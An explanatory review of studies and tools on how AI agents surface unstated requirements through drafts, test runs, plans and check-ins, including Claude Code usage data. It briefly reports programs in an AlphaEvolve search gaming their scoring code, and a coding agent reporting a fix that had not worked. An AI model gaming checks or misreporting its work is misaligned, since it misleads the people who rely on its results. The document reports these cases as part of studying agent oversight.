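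The agent would start with a rough draft whose form depended on what was unclear. If the scope was unclear, it would show a bulleted list of themes, and the user could strike one out. If the depth or tone was unclear, it would write a single finished paragraph. The draft might have buttons for removing a paper or finding more on a theme. It might also include comments where the agent was unsure or saw an alternative, partly to keep the user from fixating on the first version.

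The agent would also do a test run, going through every stage of the job with only a few papers, which can reveal problems with the process as well as the result. It might be unable to open the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, and turn to a free archive of preprints, papers shared before formal publication. The user could then name other collections to search. The user might also notice that the agent had written its outline without first grouping the papers into themes, and add that step to the instructions.

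Finally, the agent and the user would agree in advance on when to check in. The agent might stop when it reached a milestone, such as a finished outline, or when it met an ambiguity, such as a highly relevant preprint that no journal had accepted yet. While it waited for an answer, it could prepare two versions of the review's argument, one with preprints and one without. Petridis and colleagues add that check-ins should be infrequent and take little effort, because participants wanted control without constantly managing the AI.

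The researchers describe these proposals as design hypotheses and had not built or evaluated any of them. The rough draft and the check-ins both rely on the agent noticing what is unclear, which agents often fail to do. A test run depends less on this, because a locked library stops the agent whether or not it foresaw the problem. But a test run with five papers can't show what will happen when 400 papers contradict one another.

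### Testing the set-up before a long search

Another Google DeepMind group has built something close to a test run for mathematicians. AlphaEvolve is an agent that searches for better computer programs by having language models repeatedly rewrite a program and scoring each new version. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function, the code that scores each version. A full search can take several days and thousands of calls to the models, and all of that work may be useless if the evaluation function rewards the wrong thing.

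*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface meant to catch such mistakes early. An assistant turns the user's description into a complete set-up. The user then runs the starting program and the evaluation function, looks at the scores and pictures they produce, and corrects the set-up before launching the search. A "critique agent" also checks for known ways a program could earn a high score without solving the problem.

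Eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe used the system for three months on their own research problems and created more than 2,300 experiments. A few pasted in detailed descriptions, but most wrote something brief and relied heavily on the quick tests to refine it. One deliberately gave the description little thought, expecting it to be "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it". It was sensible for these users to treat the first set-up as disposable, because earlier tests inside the company had shown that both the user's description and the assistant's set-up could be wrong the first time.

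The quick tests did not catch everything, and programs that cheated often turned up during the full search. One created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The critique agent had a list of tricks the developers had already seen, so it could miss new ones.

Other problems appeared only after a search had stalled. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. The score gave no credit for near misses, so AlphaEvolve kept trying new ideas with no sign of whether it was getting closer. The mathematician and the developers discussed giving partial credit while penalising missed edges heavily. A quick test of the starting program could hardly have shown the need for this.

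The mathematicians therefore used short searches as a second kind of test. Records show that one typical participant ran a series of brief experiments on the same problem, changing the set-up between them, before running searches that lasted several days. This produced dozens of nearly identical experiments that were hard to tell apart. Asking the assistant to correct one function also sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code.

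Bäuerle and colleagues had no comparison group without the quick tests, so they can't say how many wasted searches the tests prevented. Participants also had a 45-minute introduction and could message the developers throughout. The participants' work led to several published papers, so the system was useful, but it's unclear which parts of it helped. AlphaEvolve suits problems where code can score an answer. Code can't score breezy prose, so an agent working for the sales manager would need a person to judge its test run.

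### Assumptions in an editable graph

A test run reveals an agent's assumptions through their consequences, but an agent can also display its assumptions directly. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried this with image generators in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*. When someone asked for a picture of a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, their agent drew up a "belief graph" of what the picture might contain. The graph might assign a 9 percent chance that the user wanted an American breakfast and a 35 percent chance that there should be a fork, which the user hadn't mentioned. It also listed how objects might relate, such as where the fork lay on the table.

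Each item also had an importance score, because the type of breakfast changes the picture more than the type of wood. Combining importance with uncertainty gives a rough estimate of the value of information. The user could correct the graph directly or answer the agent's questions. The agent then wrote a fuller description of the picture and built a new graph from it.

The researchers tested three ways of choosing questions. A language model simulated a user with a particular picture in mind and answered 15 questions. The table shows how well the final picture matched a detailed description of the target, where 1 is a perfect match. COCO and ImageInWords are existing collections of captioned pictures, and DesignBench is a set of 30 artistic scenes the researchers made.

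| How the agent chose its questions | COCO | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked nothing | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Formula combining uncertainty and importance | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Language model that could see the graph | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Language model with advice on asking good questions, but no graph | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

The questions clearly helped, but the agent that chose its questions without the graph did best. Hahn and colleagues found that the agent with the graph relied too much on the importance scores, which were sometimes wrong. The formula sometimes led it to ask about things the user had already mentioned, such as whether there should be a cake. On ImageInWords, two of the measures stopped improving after about ten questions. When answering, the simulated users could consult a complete description of the picture, which real users don't have.

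People then ranked four pictures for each request, one from each of the three questioning agents and one from the generator that asked no questions. Because three of the four pictures came from agents, an agent's picture would come first 75 percent of the time by chance. Hahn and colleagues report that one came first in more than 80 percent of cases. Across the three collections, the figure ranged from 79 to 87 percent for content, which is a modest advantage, and from 84 to 97 percent for style.

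The evidence for the graph itself comes from a survey of 143 people who used image generators at least once a month. After seeing the proposed features, 88 percent said a graph of the objects could help them or was likely to, compared with 91 percent for clarifying questions. Excluding those who chose "could help", the figures fall to 53 and about 60 percent. These are expectations, and the researchers didn't measure whether editing a graph led to better pictures.

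A written task may need only a list of assumptions, not a graph. Before starting the quarterly report, the agent could write down "figures in euros", "newer file for September" and "two pages on the lost customer". The manager would probably correct the first one immediately, even though nobody had asked about it. But the agent can list only the assumptions it knows it is making, and "figures in euros" may seem too obvious to write down.

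### Approval of plausible plans

Showing assumptions also does little good if the principal approves them without much thought. This matters in practice because products such as Claude Code can show people a plan to approve before the agent starts work.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. The researchers chose the tasks so that three plans were correct and three had faults. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, some could do both, and some neither.

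The table shows whether the 63 people who could do neither said they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Faulty | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card debt | Faulty | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
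| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People trusted the faulty plans about as often as the correct ones. In the credit card task, this was a fair judgement because the assistant usually completed the task anyway. He et al. still count it as misplaced trust because the plan had a fault.

The currency exchange is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The customer wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, to sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant could perform only one action per step, so it left one out. Someone comparing the plan with the request would have found both transactions there, and would have had difficulty telling from the plan that the assistant would omit one.

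The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. A step in the plan such as "select an itinerary" can't reveal that mistake, because the assistant makes the wrong choice later.

Letting people edit the plans did not make their trust more accurate. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. On the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to only about 12 percent. Editing also lowered the average quality of correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and success on the alarm task fell from about 92 percent to about 78 percent. Inviting people to edit may lead them to change things that were already right.

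Letting people correct the assistant's actions as it worked helped on one task, the trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from 6 percent to 23 percent. People could see an actual itinerary and notice that it left out something the customer had asked for, but most of these trips still went wrong. Taking part in both planning and execution also made the work more demanding, and people became no better at telling correct outcomes from wrong ones.

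The participants had less reason to be careful than a real principal would have. The money and the trip were imaginary, and a correct plan or outcome earned them a five-pence bonus. They also checked plans against someone else's written request, so they had no unstated requirements of their own. A manager reading a plan for the board's report might notice more. Current models would probably not make the currency mistake, but people may read a plan less carefully when the agent is usually right.

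### Checking decisions one at a time

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, April 2026) cites that study as a reason to let people check each step as well as the plan. The paper describes PISTA, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel. Before it starts, PISTA shows its planned actions and an editable list of decisions the user may care about, such as what to do with missing values. It then works in steps and pauses after each one.

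PISTA's pauses are a working version of the check-ins that Petridis and colleagues proposed. The PISTA researchers first tried a simpler version with eight people, who found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check. PISTA therefore pauses when it has changed data or formulas, or has made a decision that affects later steps, and groups minor operations together. At each pause, the user sees an explanation and the formula involved. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula instead of the cells.

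The user can also ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them in a new branch and keeps the old one for comparison. This addresses a problem from the first trial, where several people hesitated to correct anything because they couldn't predict what else would change.

To evaluate PISTA, Sabouri and colleagues recruited 16 people aged 21 to 31, most of them graduate students. Each did one financial task with PISTA and another with a baseline, which was the same underlying agent without the added features. The baseline changed the spreadsheet in one go and then summarised what it had done. Each task had five requirements and was meant to take no more than 15 minutes.

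| Average | PISTA | Agent without the features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Relevant points when explaining what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People understood the agent's work better with PISTA and could correct it in fewer words, and both differences were statistically significant. They also sent fewer prompts, although the paper gives two averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19, against 4.00 for the other agent. But the finished spreadsheets were hardly any better. People found roughly one extra problem in every three sessions, counting both those the tool pointed out and those they spotted themselves. With so few participants, a difference that small could be due to chance.

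Nine of the 16 participants used the list of decisions. Five people said it helped them notice discrepancies they would have missed. Another participant learned from the explanation of a step about an automatic formatting choice they wouldn't have thought to check. Some found mistakes more easily because PISTA's steps matched the way they would have done the task themselves, so any departure stood out. A principal who delegates work because they don't know how to do it would not have that advantage.

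Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one said this meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Sabouri and colleagues argue that this trust was well founded because people had watched the work and could inspect the reasoning. The results don't support that argument, since nearly half of the requirements remained unmet with either agent. Following a clear explanation can make people feel that they have checked something when they haven't.

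### What helped people catch faults

In these studies, people caught faults most easily when they could compare something specific with what they wanted. They noticed mistakes in an itinerary with real places in it, a formula next to the data it used, or a picture of a mathematical construction. Few people found the fault in a plan that described the work only in general terms.

The effort that checking takes also affects how well people do it. Sabouri and colleagues describe earlier research in which people accepted fewer of an AI's mistakes when explanations made its answers easier to verify. In another experiment, interfaces that forced people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion also reduced overreliance, but people preferred the less demanding interfaces, even though they performed worse with them. If an agent stops for approval at every step, people may therefore check its work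 carefully at first but later approve it automatically.

An agent could make its plan easier to check by stating the concrete result of each doubtful decision. A manager may quickly approve a plan for the quarterly report that says only "reconcile the September figures". They could check the decision more easily if the plan said "use the newer file, which puts September sales at 412,000 euros instead of 398,000", because they may remember which figure is right. The agent could put that decision at the top and the routine steps below it.

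Finding faults in how the agent carries out a plan requires a test run, because the plan won't reliably reveal them, however it is worded. In the currency task, a rehearsal without real money would have shown one transaction, but the customer had asked for two.

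## Claude Code: questions, plans and prototypes in daily use

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, check plans for software they want themselves, whereas the people who approved the faulty currency plan were checking it against a stranger's request. Claude Code lets Claude models read files, run commands and edit code on a developer's computer. It also gives them a tool for asking questions and a mode for planning. Usage records show how often people accept what Claude proposes.

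### How Claude consults the user

Claude could always ask questions in ordinary text, but Claude Code's developers found that answering them took users too long. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes two failed attempts to speed this up. The developers first had Claude attach questions to a finished plan, which confused the model because the answers might contradict the plan. They then asked for questions in a fixed text format that the software could turn into a form, but Claude sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. They settled on a separate tool that opens a window and halts the work until the user replies.

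According to Anthropic's documentation, each use of the tool can present up to four questions with two to four options each, and the user can type a different answer. The options give the user something to recognise, but a fixed list can also lead to a misleading answer, as it did with the student looking for housing. Companies that build the tool into their own applications can have Claude put a small mockup beside each option when the choice concerns something visual, such as a layout, so that the user reacts to a set of drafts.

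A question normally stays open until the user answers it. According to Anthropic, users who don't want to hold up the work can set a time limit of one, five or ten minutes. When it runs out, Claude continues on its own judgement and may ask again later.

In plan mode, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but it can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. This block doesn't apply in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to skip all permission checks. Anthropic lists three ways to reply to a plan: approve it and let Claude work without asking about each edit, approve it but review every edit, or send it back with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor.

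Anthropic's guide recommends planning when the user is unsure of the approach, doesn't know the code, or expects changes to several files. It recommends skipping the plan if the user could describe the change in one sentence. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a draft wasted time on jobs that were quick to redo. For a change to 2,000 files, the guide recommends a test run on two or three of them, so that the user can improve the instructions before Claude does the rest.

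Anthropic's training lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* tells engineers to question the plan before approving it. They should ask what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected, then revise the plan until an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry it out. This is a good way to find requirements that came up in conversation but were left out of the plan, though it won't find requirements that neither the engineer nor Claude has thought of.

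Users can ask for a mockup without switching to a special mode. Claude can also publish a private web page for anything that is easier to see than to read. Anthropic's example is a set of options to compare.

### When Claude should ask

These tools let Claude consult the user but don't determine when it should. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, gives general guidance on this. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude to consider the goals behind a request and the standards a user would expect but might not mention, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. It also tells Claude not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

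OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, also tells models to follow the intent behind an instruction. Its 2025 versions rely more on stated assumptions. A model should often attempt the task and say what it assumed, but it should ask first if the request is very unclear and be more cautious before a costly or irreversible action. The constitution suggests something similar for long tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. It says Claude should look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or make its choices visible and easy to reverse.

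Neither document gives a threshold for when Claude should ask a question, so how often it asks also depends on the product's settings. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews Claude's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic notes that auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on them. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August 2026.

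The reviewing model checks for actions that are dangerous or go beyond the request. It would have no reason to block a report because the figures were in euros instead of thousands of euros. Someone who wants Claude to ask about such details may need to say so, or start in plan mode.

### Why Claude stops and why users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before auto mode became the default, sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts. Claude labelled the reasons turns ended, and the table gives the most common ones.

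| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
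| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude stopped to offer a choice almost three times as often as it stopped to clarify a vague request. This fits the benchmark finding that agents ask when they can see specific alternatives. Offering a choice between two approaches can reveal a preference the user hadn't stated, but only where Claude noticed there was a choice.

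The users' reasons are harder to match to kinds of unstated requirement. The largest group, corrections and missing facts, could include a requirement the user knew but hadn't mentioned, a detail of the software, or an ordinary mistake by Claude. The 5 percent who changed the requirements may include people who wanted something new after seeing some of the work. However, most people who wanted something new didn't need to interrupt, because half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds and they could ask in their next message.

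Short turns also weaken the case for asking first. If Claude can build something in less than a minute, the user can react to the result instead of answering a question about it. But a wrong guess at the start of one of the longest turns could waste most of an hour. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The previous autumn, the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand was under 25 minutes.

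Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster than users' interruptions did as complexity rose. Plan mode, which encourages questions, may have contributed to the increase. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments, neither of which the study tested.

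People supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving every action.

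That is plausible, but part of the change may come from comparing different people. The approval figures cover only users who joined since 19 September 2025. A user would have needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February, so the experienced group consists of very heavy users who may have been more willing to trust Claude from the start. They may also have given it harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

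All these figures concern one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for software. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations to check Claude's labels. A sales manager, who can't run a test to see whether a report is right, might supervise an agent differently.

### What users say after seeing the work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a Stanford University data set that includes what users typed after each turn. The analysis covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, recorded between January and September 2026. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions with a logging tool from the company Entire. About 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code.

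In the Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns and users interrupted in about 4.5 percent. After roughly 46 percent of prompts, users pushed back against what Claude had done. Baumann and colleagues count three kinds of response as pushback:

- **Correction:** the user supplies missing information or redirects the work. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field it could have used.
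- **Rejection:** the user refuses or reverses the work. One had the agent undo a change it had already committed and asked for a completely different approach.
- **Failure report:** the user says that something doesn't work. One sent a screenshot of a feature that was still broken after the agent had reported fixing it.

Only some of this pushback concerns unstated requirements. A failure report usually means that the agent attempted the right thing but did it wrong, and asking a question beforehand would not have prevented that. Corrections and rejections are more likely to involve something the user hadn't said, though sometimes the agent ignored something the user had said.

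The 46 percent is also only a rough estimate, because a small language model assigned the labels. In a test on 100 prompts, it agreed with people 79 percent of the time on whether a prompt was pushback at all. It had instructions to lean towards pushback when it was uncertain and the prompt contained words such as "wrong" or "I said", which may have inflated the total.

The pushback rate was highest, at 74 percent, for work on the parts of a program that users see, such as pages and buttons. One other topic had the same rate, but most of its prompts came from a single project. The high rate for visible parts fits the argument that people recognise some requirements only on sight, but visible faults are also easier to notice than hidden ones. Comparing 74 percent with 46 percent also exaggerates the difference, because the analysis by topic left out very short prompts, many of which probably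 just told the agent to continue.

Users seldom changed their overall goal. Baumann and colleagues had another model classify the user's behavior in each session. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6 percent of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0 percent of the others. Kim and colleagues found a similarly low rate of reversals in their writing study. A nitpicker may still be forming requirements, because someone can want the same page throughout and still discover how it should look while correcting it.

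Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while SWE-chat found the opposite. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising. They appear to have counted uses of the question tool, whereas Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn ended, so a question in ordinary text at the end of a reply may count in Anthropic's study but not in SWE-chat. Auto mode is unlikely to explain the difference, because SWE-chat's rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

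The people in SWE-chat are also unusual because they were early users of a new tool and were willing to publish their conversations. About 16 percent of the sessions came from Entire's own project. Sessions in which someone completely abandoned the agent's work never entered the data, so the worst misunderstandings may be missing.

### How often users reject plans

Claude Code users review plans much more critically than permission prompts. They reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Similarly, in SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan made up 0.1 percent of all agent actions but was the last action in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues conclude that people often step in just before the agent starts carrying out its plan.

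This is more encouraging than the experiment in which people trusted faulty plans about as often as correct ones. Developers have to keep working with the software they plan. They also choose when to plan, probably for tasks where they expect to disagree with part of the plan.

A rejection rate doesn't measure how well people judge plans, though. Some of the rejected plans may have been sound, and some of the approved ones will have had faults that nobody saw. The rate also combines different reactions, because users have to send a plan back the same way whether they want one more detail or think the whole approach is wrong.

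### A practitioner's guide to unknowns

In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (July 2026), Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, describes how to use drafts and questions together. Shihipar writes that Fable is the first model for which the quality of the work depends mainly on how well the user can clarify what is still unknown. The guide sorts what a user knows into four groups, shown here with examples from the quarterly report.

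| Group | Meaning in the guide | In the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | What the user puts in the prompt | The report is for the board |
| Known unknowns | What the user knows they haven't worked out | How long the report should be |
| Unknown knowns | What is too obvious to write down, but the user would recognise | Figures in thousands, no breezy prose |
| Unknown unknowns | What the user hasn't considered, including how good the result could be | How to present the lost customer |

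Shihipar's third group shares its name with the "unknown known" of Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, but they defined theirs by what the analyst hasn't heard, while Shihipar's depends on what the user is aware of. Shihipar's group combines requirements that the user knows but hasn't said with those the user recognises only on sight. The fourth group covers a user who doesn't know enough about a subject to have a standard, a case missing from the earlier categories.

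For unknown knowns, Shihipar asks for prototypes before Claude builds a working version. One sample prompt requests a single web page with four "wildly different design directions" for a dashboard, so that the user can react to them. Another asks for a mockup of a toolbar with invented data before Claude changes the real program. Shihipar prototypes first because a small change to a feature can require very different code, and an agent may have trouble undoing what it has already built. Asking for very different versions also guards against the fixation that four similar pictures can produce.

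After the prototypes, Shihipar has Claude ask interview questions one at a time. The instruction to start with questions whose answers would change the program's architecture, or basic structure, applies the concept of value of information.

In the invented example about asking and drafting, the opposite of Shihipar's order did best. Shihipar's order makes sense when the user can take in a mockup at a glance and couldn't have described the design. For the disputed September figures, it would still be better to start with a question.

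Next, Claude writes a plan that opens with the decisions the user is most likely to change, such as how the program stores data and what its users will see, and ends with routine changes. Shihipar then starts a new session and gives it the plan and the prototype. A similar fresh start helped models in Laban and colleagues' experiments, and Anthropic's general advice is to start a new session after two failed corrections. In tips published by Anthropic, the Claude Code team recommends returning to plan mode as soon as work goes wrong.

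Even a careful plan will miss something, so Shihipar also has Claude keep a log of its decisions. If an unexpected case forces Claude to depart from the plan, it picks the conservative option, records it under "Deviations" and continues. The user isn't interrupted and can still find the assumption later. This suits choices that are easy to reverse, but the user should know about an action like opening customer records before it happens.

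Shihipar accepts a large change only after getting a perfect score on a quiz that Claude has written about it. Taking the quiz requires more of the user than reading an explanation, but Claude writes the questions, so they are unlikely to cover a problem that Claude missed.

In the guide's most useful case, drafts did not help. Shihipar was using Claude Code to edit the launch video for Fable, and the picture looked muted. It needed colour grading (adjusting a film's colours), which Shihipar knew almost nothing about. Shihipar first tried to have Claude make several variations to choose from, then realised that choosing required knowing what good colour grading looks like, and asked Claude to explain the subject instead.

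Showing several drafts draws out a judgement the person can already make, and here the person couldn't make one. The sales manager can tell breezy prose from plain prose without any training, but might have the same trouble choosing among three ways to adjust the sales figures for seasonal effects. The manager would probably still pick one, and the agent could mistake that guess for a requirement. The agent would first have to explain briefly what each method does to the figures. The case shows why the variations failed, but the guide doesn't say how the video turned out, so it's unclear how well the lesson worked.

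### Other developers' accounts

Shihipar builds the product and knows it extremely well, but the guide is testimony, without measurements or a comparison with another way of working. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) offers a partial check. In the first part of the study, the researchers analysed articles and a recorded coding session by four well-known programmers who had written about using coding agents in 2025: Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison. They chose people who discussed failures as well as successes and said they had no ties to the companies selling the tools.

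These programmers also used agents to try out several approaches quickly and pick the most promising. Agents could suggest alternatives or draft a specification. But all four established the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything, and they made the architectural decisions themselves. Shihipar begins earlier, with a problem that may still be vague, and uses the agent to work out what to ask for.

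The difference may be partly due to timing. The four accounts describe agents from before November 2025, when more reliable models arrived and made it less risky to hand over a vague problem. Ververs and colleagues also surveyed developers in 2026 and found that agents had become much more involved in the work, while people still held themselves accountable for the result. They describe their research as purely exploratory and don't claim it represents developers in general.

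The four programmers agree that showing alternatives is worthwhile when an agent can make them easily. They had no product to promote, so their accounts are useful support for that part of the guide. The accounts don't show how well the method works for less skilled users, because all four programmers were experts before coding agents existed and could tell a good design from a bad one. People who delegate work they don't understand will more often be in the position Shihipar was in with the video.
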